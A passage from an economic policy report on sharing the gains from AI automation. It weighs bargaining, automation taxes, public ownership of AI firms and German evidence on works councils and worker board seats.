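A project can remain profitable after workers take their share and still go to another country. The company whose system had a resale value of 80 would make a profit of 5 at home. Suppose the same system would return only 115 abroad, but no union there could claim any of it. If the company needs only one system, it will choose the foreign site and make 15, even though the company and its workers would together have gained twice that at home.

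Delay can have the same effect. Each month of negotiation costs the insurer 1.25 million euros in savings, and a foreign rival that starts a year earlier has an extra 15 million to spend on lower premiums. The German metal employers' association Gesamtmetall warned in 2023 that upsetting the balance of codetermination rights could make Germany a less attractive place to do business. Südwesttextil likewise argues in *Modernisierung der betrieblichen Mitbestimmung* (2026) that business decisions should remain free of codetermination.

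The strength of this argument depends on the kind of investment. A company can put a new data centre or software team in many countries, but a hospital has to automate where its patients are. Unions also worry about mobility, but they see a company's ability to avoid its works council as a reason to extend the council's rights. They complain that works councils have few or no rights over decisions taken abroad, as the Deutscher Juristentag notes.

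### How a falling labour share can raise wages

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a declining labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. This result fits the employers' case better than *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, which David Autor also co-wrote.

The average hourly wage equals output per hour times the labour share. If an hour of work produces 100 euros and workers receive 60%, the wage is 60 euros. If automation then cuts the share to 55%, the wage rises only if output per hour grows by more than about 9%. It would rise to 66 euros if output reached 120 euros an hour, but fall to 57.75 if output reached only 105.

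Autor and Kausik then ask which labour share would produce the highest wage. A larger share gives workers more of each euro, but it can also reduce output because the economy automates fewer tasks. These two effects cancel out at the "wage-maximizing labour share". Above that share, more automation raises the average wage even as workers' share of income falls.

They prove that this point depends only on the amount of capital per hour worked. The proof assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as many workers with twice as much equipment produce exactly twice as much, so the size of the economy doesn't affect the result.

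To find out which side of the peak each country is on, they fitted a standard production formula to data from the United States, Japan and ten European countries. They estimate that the labour share is above the wage-maximizing level in all twelve. In the United States, a fall of 1% in the share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) would raise the average wage by 2.4%. Between 1954 and 2019 the American share fell by about 0.1% a year, which they estimate contributed 16% of real wage growth. Most of the rest came from higher productivity and more capital per worker. In the other countries the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they estimate this held wage growth back by about 6%.

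These estimates are much weaker than the proof. In the simplest version of the formula, a 1% fall in the labour share changes the wage by (share × ln *k*) − 1 per cent, where *k* is capital per hour. With a share of 60% and 200 dollars of capital per hour, the wage rises by 2.2%, close to the American estimate. But if the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, *k* is 0.2 and the wage falls by 2%. Refitting the formula in the new unit might offset some of the difference, but a real effect on wages shouldn't depend on the unit. The 16% figure comes from the same formula, so it is a poor basis for deciding how much bargaining to allow.

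The assumption of a competitive economy matters even more for bargaining. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if the labour share falls because companies have market power or extract rents, they expect wages to fall directly, with no compensating gain. AI may make that more likely. Training a large model is very expensive, but the developer can then sell it to millions of customers without training it again. This cost structure violates constant returns and favours a few large vendors. Unions also have most to bargain over where companies earn more than a competitive market would allow, and Autor and Kausik's model excludes that situation.

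Even if the estimates are right, they count only against agreements that prevent useful automation. A union that lets the insurer install its software and then negotiates a share of the profit doesn't lower output per hour, as long as the insurer expected to share the profit and still found the investment worthwhile.

An average wage can also hide large losses because it covers only hours worked, so a claims handler who never finds another job is not counted. Autor and Kausik warn that a falling labour share may reduce wages in some sectors and will increase inequality, because relatively few people own most of the capital. They compare the political danger to that in mineral-rich countries, where a small elite often controls both the wealth and the state. Their counterexample is Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens.

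## The case that taxes and public ownership must do the work instead

Norway's government collects oil money for the whole country, so citizens don't depend on oil workers to bargain for a share. Some economists and politicians want to treat the gains from AI similarly. A strong union at the insurer can claim part of the 15 million euros the company saves. But it has no claim on the AI vendor's profits, and it can do little for the shops where 333 laid-off claims handlers used to spend their pay.

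AI vendors may also leave other companies with less profit for their workers to bargain over. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that smaller firms can come to depend on licensing terms that limit their margins.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model competing firms that automate so much that they reduce their own profits as well as their workers' income. They argue that bargaining can't fully correct this, but a tax on automation can.

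### How the layoff trap works

In the model, each of an industry's identical firms decides how many jobs to hand over to AI. The values below keep the proportions of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, scaled up to a wage of 60,000 euros.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing firms | 1 to 50 |
| L | Jobs at each firm before automation | 1,000 |
| w | Yearly cost of a worker | 60,000 |
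| c | Yearly cost of AI that does the same job | 18,000 |
| s | Saving per automated job, w − c | 42,000 |
| α | Share of its jobs that a firm automates | The firm's choice |
| k | How fast automation gets harder: fitting AI into the next job costs kα | 60,000 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products | 50% |
| η | Share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 30% |
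| ℓ | Sales the industry loses per automated job, λ(1 − η)w | 21,000 |
| A | Spending on the industry's products from other sources | Fixed |

A laid-off worker loses 60,000 euros in pay and recovers 18,000 through a new job or benefits. The worker would have spent half of the missing 42,000 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 21,000 in sales. If the industry has ten firms that all sell the same amount at the same price, they share this loss equally. The firm that automated the job keeps the whole saving of 42,000 and loses only 2,100 in sales. The other nine lose 18,900 between them.

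Each firm keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into the next job equals the saving minus its own lost sales:

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales and stop earlier, at 35% of jobs in this example:

α = (s − ℓ) / k

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the "over-automation wedge". It grows with the number of firms.

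| Firms | Sales a firm loses per job it automates | Jobs automated | Profit each firm gains from automation | Income of each firm's original workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000 | 35% | 3.7 million | 45.3 million |
| 2 | 10,500 | 52.5% | 2.8 million | 38.0 million |
| 10 | 2,100 | 66.5% | 0.7 million | 32.1 million |
| 50 | 420 | 69.3% | 0.1 million | 30.9 million |

In a model with fifty competing firms, the firms automate about twice as many jobs as a monopolist would and gain almost nothing from it. Foresight doesn't help them, because each firm's best level of automation is the same whatever its rivals do.

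### Severance pay from one employer

Suppose workers win severance pay of σ for each automated job. The firm's saving falls from s to s − σ, so it automates less. The workers also spend part of the severance on the industry's products, which reduces the lost sales from ℓ to ℓ − λσ. The remaining wedge is:

(1 − 1/N)(ℓ − λσ) / k

Severance of one year's pay, spread over five years, makes σ 12,000 euros a year. If the staff of all ten firms win this, automation falls from 66.5% to 47.5% of jobs, and the wedge shrinks from 31.5 to 22.5 percentage points. The wedge would disappear only if severance replaced all the income workers lose, which in this example would cost 42,000 euros a year per job, as much as the AI saves.

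Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas explain that the remaining harm falls on people outside the negotiation. Most of the lost sales reduce profits at rival firms. Workers at those firms who keep their jobs earn the same wage as before, so they have no reason to bargain with the firm that is automating.

But the size of the wedge depends on the benchmark. Firms pay every euro of severance and get only half of it back in sales, so severance also lowers the level of automation that is best for them jointly, from 35% to 25%. The wedge is 22.5 points when measured from 25%, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge the automation tax against the original 35%. They don't make this calculation, but their equations imply that severance of about 19,900 euros a year for five years, roughly 20 months' pay in total, would also bring ten firms to 35%.

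So severance can be large enough to stop the excess automation. Winning it at all ten firms is harder, because if only one union succeeds, the other nine firms automate as much as before.

### Why a voluntary pact breaks down

Since firms lose profit by automating too much, they might agree to stop at 35%. If all ten keep the agreement, each gains 3.7 million euros from automation. But any one of them could gain another 3 million by secretly going to 66.5%, which would cost the other nine a combined 6 million.

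A partial pact doesn't achieve much either. If five of the ten firms sign, they will agree to automate 52.5% of their jobs, because half of the sales they save by holding back go to firms outside the pact. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily check how much of a rival's work AI does. By the time they find out, the rival has already paid for the automation and dismissed the staff, which threats of retaliation can't undo.

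The trap is worse when all jobs are equally easy to automate and AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If AI saved 15,000 euros per job and cost nothing to integrate, each of the ten firms would automate everything and end up 6 million euros worse off than if none had automated.

### Which remedies work in the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare several policies. This is what their formulas give for ten firms:

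| Policy | Jobs automated | Best level for the firms jointly | Wedge, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% | 35% | 28.6 |
| Severance of a year's pay at every firm | 47.5% | 25% | 22.5 |
| Retraining that doubles η to 60% | 68% | 50% | 18 |
| Tax of 18,900 euros a year per automated job | 35% | 35% | 0 |

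A universal basic income raises A, the spending from other sources, by the same amount however many jobs a firm automates. A profit tax takes the same percentage of profit whatever the firm decides. The firm keeps less of the gain from each automated job, but any job worth automating before the tax still is. Neither policy therefore changes how many jobs firms automate.

The automation tax makes firms stop automating earlier. The right rate is ℓ(1 − 1/N), the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would spend part of the revenue on retraining. Retraining makes automation less harmful, so firms can automate more and the government can lower the tax over time.

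Profit-sharing helps a little because workers spend some of the profits on the industry's products. But no firm would introduce it for that reason, because in an industry of ten firms, a firm gets back five cents in sales for each euro it gives its workers.

### An agreement that binds every firm

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that collective bargaining fails because a voluntary agreement among firms isn't self-enforcing. They don't consider a sectoral agreement that the government extends to every firm in the industry. Their argument may not apply to such an agreement, though that is this report's inference from their model.

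Extension binds firms that would otherwise stay outside the agreement, and courts can enforce the agreement against firms that break it. The agreement can require severance for each job that AI replaces, rather than limit α, which rivals can't observe. A dismissed worker knows whether the employer has paid. In the model, a euro of severance reduces the saving from automation by the same amount as a euro of tax.

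Employers would still have reason to resist. With severance of 20 months' pay at all ten firms, each firm's gain from automation falls from 0.7 million to 0.2 million euros, while the income of its original workers rises from 32 million to 52 million. The firms would prefer a binding limit of 35% without severance, which would earn them 3.7 million each. That leaves room for a deal in which the union accepts lower severance in return for the limit, if someone can monitor it.

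A firm can also avoid paying severance by automating the jobs of people who leave instead of replacing them. To prevent this, an agreement would have to cover posts that the firm abolishes as well as people it dismisses.

A more basic problem is that workers rarely spend half their income on their own industry's products. Suppose insurance staff spend 3% of their income on insurance. Insurers then lose only about 1,300 euros in sales per automated job, and they would automate 68% of jobs even if they decided together. Most of the lost spending would have gone to landlords, shops and restaurants, which take no part in insurance bargaining. An extended agreement therefore makes insurers consider each other's losses, but only a national agreement or a national tax could make them consider the rest of the economy's.

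Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a country that taxes automation unilaterally could push it offshore, and an expensive sectoral agreement could do the same when the gains arise abroad.

### How far to trust the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms still automate too much when most of the model's simplifications are relaxed. If wages fall as people lose their jobs, the excess shrinks but doesn't disappear. If owners spend half their profits on the industry's products, ten firms automate 63.6% of jobs instead of 66.5%. Better AI makes the problem worse, because each firm tries to take customers from its rivals by producing more, and these efforts cancel out.

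The model's treatment of prices is more questionable. In the basic version, firms always produce the same amount, so a fall in demand lowers prices but not output. Customers then get the same goods for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count only profits and workers' income in euros, so they treat the lower prices as a loss to firms but not as a gain to buyers. They acknowledge that this understates the benefit to consumers when AI raises output.

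They also say they have identified a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. Such a crisis would show up as mass layoffs together with falling profits, but American profits reached a record share of income in 2026. That record doesn't refute the model, since layoffs may still be too few for the effect to show, but it makes the trap a weak reason to give up on bargaining now.

### Taxing AI

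A tax can slow automation, share its gains or do both. The profit tax fails in the model only because it doesn't slow automation. That is an advantage when the goal is to share the gains, because the government can take 4.5 million of the insurer's 15 million euros and the software will still be worth buying, provided the insurer can deduct its costs in full. The tax also applies to companies with no union.

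*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from taxes on data centres to taxes on layoffs, without recommending any one. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. If AI moves income from wages to capital, which the United States taxes more lightly, the economy could grow while tax revenue shrinks.

A profit tax would currently miss some of the most important AI developers. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

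Some American bills would therefore tax sales. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August, would tax large AI companies on their revenue from AI products or on the value of the tokens they sell, whichever is higher. Tokens are the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and price their services. The tax rate would rise with unemployment. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the money from the tax would pay for jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care.

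A sales tax is a blunt way to discourage layoffs. In the ten-firm example, AI costs 18,000 euros per job, so a sales tax would need a rate of 105% to match the automation tax of 18,900 euros, even if vendors passed all of it on to buyers. It would also make the aircraft mechanic's AI assistant more expensive, even though that tool makes workers more valuable. Under Casar's bill, however, a company that deploys an open-weight model, which it can download and run itself, pays the tax only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs.

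Other proposals focus on people who have lost their jobs. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use taxes on AI and digital advertising to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*. Senator Ron Wyden wants to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. In the model, both would raise η, which would reduce the harm from each layoff as well as help the person who lost the job.

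### Owning part of the AI companies

Public ownership can capture gains before they appear as profit, because investors already pay for them in the share price. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Fortune reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it considers harmful. That would give the public a say over what AI companies build, but not over which jobs an insurer replaces with their products.

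The dividend is uncertain because a 5% payout on $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year, and several leading developers have no profits to distribute. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell, but a fund that owned half the stock would lose value too. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work offshore.

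Smaller stakes have some unexpected supporters. OpenAI has reportedly proposed donating 1–5% of its equity to a public fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. President Trump has spoken of making Americans partners in the AI revolution, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Vice President Vance says that Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. If every company in Sanders's plan gave 5% instead of 50%, the plan's dividend would be about $100 per person.

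A universal dividend reaches people whom no union represents, including those who have never had a job, but each person receives little. A thousand dollars replaces less than 2% of a claims handler's pay, so a laid-off handler also needs severance, unemployment benefits or a new job.

### Who would push for it

Supporters of bargaining can reply that taxes and dividends need an organised group behind them, because public approval may not be enough. In one poll that Ramzanali cites, 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, yet those companies still receive large tax breaks. They have a lot to lose from a new tax and can pay lobbyists to fight it. A voter who stands to gain a thousand dollars a year has much less reason to campaign for one.

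Even the automation tax would face opposition from the firms it is supposed to help. In the ten-firm example, each firm would pay 6.6 million euros a year and end up 2.9 million worse off than before automation, unless the government returned the money. If the revenue goes to displaced workers instead, someone has to defend that choice in every budget.

Unions can press governments for taxes and public ownership over many years, and they can sometimes offer concessions in return. In Ireland's social pact of 1987, they accepted pay rises of about 2.5% a year for three years, and the government promised to cut income tax and maintain the value of welfare benefits. Unions have also campaigned for collective ownership, as in Sweden's wage-earner funds. An AI pact could follow the Irish pattern, with unions accepting automation and modest raises in return for an AI tax that pays for retraining.

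Such a trade works only if unions could otherwise win larger raises or delay the technology. American unions bargain mostly with single companies and cannot offer wage restraint nationwide. Unions also do not equally represent everyone who might need the money, because their members are mostly people with jobs, who may prefer higher pay to better benefits for workers already replaced.

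## What works councils and worker seats on boards have done

Economists have used two comparisons among German companies to study whether having worker representatives inside a firm changes how automation affects workers and how the firm divides its income. The first is among hundreds of factories that bought their first robots within a few years of each other, some with a works council and some without. The second is between two groups of small companies that, because of a legal compromise in 1994, differ mainly in whether workers hold a third of the board seats.

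### The first robots in German plants

In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) followed production workers in German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They used an annual survey of about 15,000 workplaces to identify which plants had robots and which had a works council. They used social security records to track each worker's jobs and wages, including those of people who later left the plant.

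The study paired each worker in a robot-adopting plant with a similar worker in a plant that had never used robots. Paired workers had the same sex, industry and broad occupation, and similar wages and experience. Their plants were similar in size, and either both had a works council or neither did. Everyone had worked at their plant for at least two years before the robots arrived, so the sample leaves out specialists hired to run them. It contains 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

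The calculation compares two differences. Among plants with a council, it takes the share of workers who stay when robots arrive and subtracts the share who stay in matching plants without robots. It then does the same among plants without a council. The gap between the two results is the effect of having a council during automation. These round numbers are only an illustration, but they produce roughly the effect that Findeisen and colleagues found:

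| Workers still at the plant after three years | Robots | No robots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works council | 91% | 87% | +4 points |
| No works council | 87% | 87% | 0 |

The full calculation also removes any gap between the groups that existed before the robots arrived.

Where there was a works council, workers in plants that adopted robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay than their counterparts in plants that didn't. That is a large effect, because only about 12% of workers left their plant within three years. Without a council, robots didn't increase retention, and three years later the workers exposed to them were about 1 percentage point less likely to have a job anywhere.

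Works councils helped younger and older workers stay at the plant to about the same extent, but this mattered more for older workers because younger workers who left generally found other jobs. In plants without a council, workers aged 55 and over were about 3 percentage points less likely to be employed anywhere three years after the plant adopted robots. A council raised their chance of having a job by about 2 percentage points.

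The effect of councils on retention depended on how easily a plant could replace workers, which Findeisen and colleagues measured by comparing vacancies with job seekers in the plant's region and occupations. Councils clearly raised retention in the quarter of plants where labour was easiest to find. In the rest, plants with and without a council kept similar shares of their workers. Managers who struggle to hire already have a reason to keep their staff, so a council adds little.

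### Protection against pay cuts

Councils had no measurable effect on average wages when robots arrived, either among production workers or in the workforce as a whole. But wages in routine manual jobs, the ones robots are most likely to take over, ended up about 3.5% higher with a council than without one. At these workers' typical wage in the sample, about 95 euros per calendar day, that comes to roughly 1,200 euros a year.

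These workers' pay fell after the robots arrived in plants without a council and stayed roughly level in plants with one. A German council has a say in where each worker is placed on the wage scale, so it can resist a demotion. The estimates for older workers point the same way but are too imprecise to rely on. All of the wage results cover only people who stayed at the plant, so they leave out the earnings of those who lost their jobs.

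### Better robots, more training and fewer new hires

Findeisen and colleagues also compared the plants themselves. Among first-time adopters of similar size in the same industry, those with a council differed from those without one as follows:

| Gap between plants with and without a council | Before robots | During adoption | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in training | +4.9 points | +14.5 points | +7.0 points |
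| Value added per worker | +12% | +16% | +30% |
| New hires in half a year | −3.4 | −7.2 | −3.7 |

Only the 14.5-point training gap, the final 30% productivity gap and the shortfall of 7.2 hires are statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce differences this large.

Plants with a works council didn't buy more robots per worker than plants without one, but they seem to have bought better ones. Their share of cage robots, the powerful kind that has to work behind a safety fence, was about 17 percentage points higher. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that councils discourage so-so automation by making dismissals costly.

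If that were the whole explanation, plants with a council should also adopt robots less often, since they would turn down the mediocre projects. The estimated adoption rate is 0.4 percentage points lower with a council, compared with an average of 1.6%. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the data can't show whether councils reduce adoption.

The rise in training is easier to interpret. The gap of 14.5 percentage points is substantial, given that about 30% of workers in these plants received training in the years around adoption, and it was similar for people in simple and skilled jobs. Workers who expect to keep their jobs may be more willing to learn skills that only their own employer values, as Freeman and Lazear's theory of works councils predicts.

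Plants with a council kept more of their workers but hired fewer new ones, and their total employment was about the same as in plants without a council. Councils may therefore have saved existing workers' jobs by reducing openings for new ones, and shareholders may have given up little. The estimate of total employment is rough, however, and a difference of up to about 10% in either direction could have gone undetected.

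Findeisen and colleagues don't report the labour share. But if the productivity gap widened from 12% to 30% while average wages didn't respond, the share must have fallen in plants with a council relative to plants without one. A plant that had been paying 60% of its value added to workers would now pay about 52%. The productivity figures are too imprecise to show that this happened, but there is no sign in them that councils won workers a larger part of the gain.

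### How far the comparison can be trusted

Plants do not get works councils at random, and those that have one are on average larger, more productive and better paying. The matching deals with much of this by comparing workers in plants with a council only with workers in other plants that have one, so the permanent advantages of such plants cancel out.

Robot adoption may also have differed in other ways between plants with and without a council. For example, if plants with a council tended to buy robots while they were expanding, their workers might have stayed because of the expansion. Findeisen and colleagues checked this by controlling for plant size and for simultaneous investment in buildings or computer systems. The effect on retention remained, although it built up more slowly and was estimated less precisely when they controlled for investment.

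Two problems are harder to dismiss. The matching ignores whether a collective agreement covers the plant, so some of the effect may be due to the union. The margins of error also treat each matched pair of workers as independent, even though workers in the same plant share managers and an order book. With 718 plants, the published margins are probably too small. The results on training, productivity and robot quality are weaker still, and Findeisen and colleagues describe them as patterns, not causal effects.

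### Young people and regions with strong unions

A plant-level study can't follow people who were never hired. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, come closer to capturing them by looking at 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. They had no count of robots in each region, so they predicted it from the region's industries. A region with many car factories, for instance, should have received many more robots than one that makes furniture.

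Each additional robot meant an estimated 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs in a region and about 2 more jobs outside manufacturing, mostly in services to other businesses, so total employment barely changed. People who already worked in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their original plant, and three-quarters of this increase came from workers who changed occupations within the plant. Their new occupations tended to be better paid and less routine.

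A little over half of the lost manufacturing jobs were ones that young people would have entered. Many young people started in services instead, and more went to university, so they may not have been worse off in the long run. Among existing workers, those who stayed at their plant gained, and those who had to leave suffered significant losses. These gains and losses roughly cancel out, so average earnings don't show them.

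Dauth and colleagues then divided the regions by their 1993 union density. The table gives the effect of one extra robot per 1,000 workers, as a percentage of the region's 1994 manufacturing employment.

| Effect on manufacturing employment | Stronger unions | Weaker unions |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who stay at their plant | +0.26% | +0.13% |
| Young people who enter manufacturing | −0.13% | −0.42% |
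| Total | −0.26% | −0.75% |

Retention was twice as high where unions were stronger. More surprisingly, young people also lost less there. They would have lost more if unions had simply protected existing workers at the expense of newcomers.

That is reassuring, but it doesn't cancel out the hiring shortfall in plants with a council. Regions with many union members may differ in other ways, and Dauth and colleagues don't claim that unions caused the difference. The margins of error are also wide enough that chance could explain the gap between the two columns. Strong unions didn't help people find another manufacturing job once they had left their plant.

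### Do works councils slow technology down?

German employers complain that works councils delay digital systems. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2018) provide some support for this in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* They used a 2016 survey of workplaces about technologies such as autonomous robots, data analysis tools and cloud services, and weighted the answers so that plants with and without a council were alike on average. Plants with a council had significantly less digital equipment.

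The result reversed in plants where many jobs are physically demanding. Among these plants, those with a council had more digital equipment, presumably because council members welcome machines that take over the lifting. Genz and colleagues also caution that, in any such comparison, new technology may be the reason a council exists, because workers may set one up in response to management's announcement of a restructuring.

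Evidence from other countries is more favourable to worker representation. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, analysed more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives used more robots and digital tools. The association was stronger where national or industry-wide organisations set wages. This fits Freeman and Lazear's argument that councils work best when others have already decided how to divide the surplus.

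Belloc and colleagues ran a better test of cause and effect in Italy, where employees gain the right to a representative body once their firm has more than 15 workers. They compared firms just above and just below that limit. Representation had no significant effect on robot purchases, but it raised the share of firms that bought advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points. Firms with representatives also reported more training, and employment didn't change. The results vary with the statistical method, and findings from firms this small may not apply to an insurer with thousands of workers.

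These studies don't show that councils consistently hold technology back. But the result most relevant to office software, the German one on digital equipment, is negative. The surveys are also poorly suited to detecting delay, because a company that gets its software a year late due to negotiations still counts as a user once it has it.

### A third of the seats

Worker directors vote on a company's largest decisions, so they might have more influence over its income than a works council does. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) provides the best evidence on this.

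From 1952, nearly all German stock corporations, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. In 1994 the government wanted to end this requirement for companies with up to 500 employees, but the opposition, which controlled the upper house, wanted to keep it. They agreed that companies registered before 10 August 1994 would keep their worker directors permanently and that newer ones would need them only if they grew beyond 500 employees.

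The compromise created something close to an experiment. Jäger and colleagues compared the wages and finances of companies founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after it. They found no sign that founders had delayed registration to avoid having worker directors, and there was little time to do so because politicians reached the deal only in late May. Older companies can't remove their worker directors by registering again as a new stock corporation. Among small listed companies, workers held 29% of board seats in the older group and about 3% in the newer one.

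They also made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules didn't change, to check whether companies founded before August 1994 differed from later ones for reasons unrelated to the board.

| Outcome | Effect of worker directors | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for comparable workers | 0.4–2.3% higher | The main comparisons rule out more than about 4% |
| Labour share | About 3 points lower | Not significant, but rules out a rise of more than 3 points |
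| Value added per worker | 2–8% higher | Not significant, with a wide margin of error |
| Fixed assets per worker | 56–80% higher | Weakly to clearly significant, with a very wide margin of error |

Rent sharing didn't change either. Among companies without worker directors, those with 10% more value added per worker paid about 0.7% more. Among companies with worker directors, the figure was about 0.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Wages didn't rise even in the most productive firms, where there was more to share, or in industries where few collective agreements apply. Existing union pay agreements therefore don't seem to be the only reason worker directors didn't raise wages.

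### What happened to the hold-up problem

Among the German companies, those with worker directors had more fixed assets per worker. The size of the increase is very uncertain, but the estimates make a large fall unlikely. This contradicts the hold-up argument, which predicts that companies invest less when workers can claim part of the return afterwards. The companies also show no sign of what the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling warned of in 1979, that under codetermination workers would start "eating up" the firm until it could no longer raise capital.

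This result only partly answers the hold-up argument, because rent sharing did not change and shareholders therefore had little to fear. It shows that having a minority of worker directors is safe for investment, but not that a union with the power to strike would be equally safe.

Belloc and colleagues cite several studies that link unions to lower investment, particularly in industries where companies can't recover much of what they spend. Grout's model predicts this pattern, but Belloc and colleagues also cite studies that find no such effect.

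The 1994 reform also provides little evidence about boards on which workers hold half the votes. An older study cited by Jäger and colleagues estimated that average wages in coal and steel, where workers gained full parity in 1951, rose by 6% compared with other industries. The study relies on wage averages for whole industries, so other changes in coal and steel could account for some of the increase. But it suggests that worker directors might win higher pay if shareholders couldn't outvote them.

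### Finland and France

The results from small German companies could be peculiar to Germany, but they can be compared with results from two countries that introduced worker directors more recently. In 1991, Finland gave employees in firms with at least 150 workers a right to representation. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, report small positive effects on wages there and larger ones on labour productivity, with no harm to investment or firm survival. Finnish firms and their workers negotiate the form of representation, and they often choose information sharing over formal power.

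France is a harder test because relations between unions and employers are much more hostile there. A 2015 law required companies with at least 1,000 employees to appoint one or two worker directors. In *A Seat at the Table*, Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025) compared companies just above and below that threshold, before and after the change. They needed the earlier years because a 2002 law already gave laid-off workers at companies above the threshold a paid period of retraining and job search.

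Mina and colleagues found little or no change in wages and the labour share in most of their estimates. Job security improved somewhat. The share of employees on fixed-term contracts, which had been about 5%, fell by 1 to 2.2 percentage points in most estimates. Fewer people also left their companies, but only the largest estimate of this effect is statistically significant. They found no damage to productivity, profits or investment.

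Studies of individual companies could miss effects that appear only when a law covers a whole country, for example if all employers have to raise pay to compete for staff. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing countries that passed codetermination laws with a weighted average of countries that hadn't. Across ten major reforms in Europe since 1960, they found no significant change in wage growth, the labour share or productivity growth. Ten reforms are too few for precise estimates, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

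### Why the effects are so small

Jäger and colleagues offer three explanations, each with different implications for using codetermination to share the gains from AI. One is that the laws give workers little power. Shareholders who vote together can nearly always overrule worker directors, and in surveys and interviews, worker representatives say they have little influence over most company decisions beyond those about immediate working conditions.

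Worker seats on boards may also add little because European managers already consult their staff informally. Surveys suggest that workers in companies without formal codetermination are almost as involved in major decisions as worker representatives are in companies with it. Board seats might add more in the United States, where managers and workers cooperate less.

The third explanation is that industry-wide agreements and employment law have already achieved most of what codetermination could. Jäger and colleagues consider this the most speculative of the three, because the few available tests don't show larger effects of codetermination where fewer workers have a collective agreement.

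The French results also make the second explanation, that a cooperative culture makes board seats redundant, less convincing. If it were right, board seats should have mattered more in France, where labour relations are adversarial, but the results there are similar to those in Germany and Finland. That leaves lack of power as the most plausible reason, although French boards usually have only one or two worker directors, so the French results also reflect a weaker form of representation.

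The lack-of-power explanation also fits the difference between boards and works councils. German councils can contest dismissals and demotions, and workers in plants with a council were more likely to keep their jobs and pay grades. Councils have no right to negotiate the wage level, and average wages didn't respond. So far, representation inside the firm has done much more to secure workers' jobs and training than their income, and no good evidence shows that it has raised the labour share anywhere.

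### From factory robots to office software

Most of these plants automated on a small scale. According to Findeisen and colleagues, the average new adopter had between three and four robots in 2018. Dauth and colleagues estimate that each robot displaces 1.7 manufacturing jobs, so that many robots would displace about six people. A council can find other work for six people far more easily than for the 333 claims handlers whose jobs the insurer wants to automate.

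The way factories kept their workers may also be hard to repeat with AI. Most of the extra retention came from people who changed occupation at the same plant, which is possible only if the plant has other work for them. Companies that buy robots typically expand, often by taking business from competitors. An insurer that uses AI to process the same number of claims with fewer people doesn't create other jobs for them, unless lower premiums bring in many new customers.

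In plants with a council, training surged while robots were being installed and then fell back, because the robots went on doing the same tasks. AI software can take on new tasks with each update, so one round of retraining might protect a job for only a year or two. For example, a claims handler who retrains to check the software's decisions may find that the next version needs much less checking.

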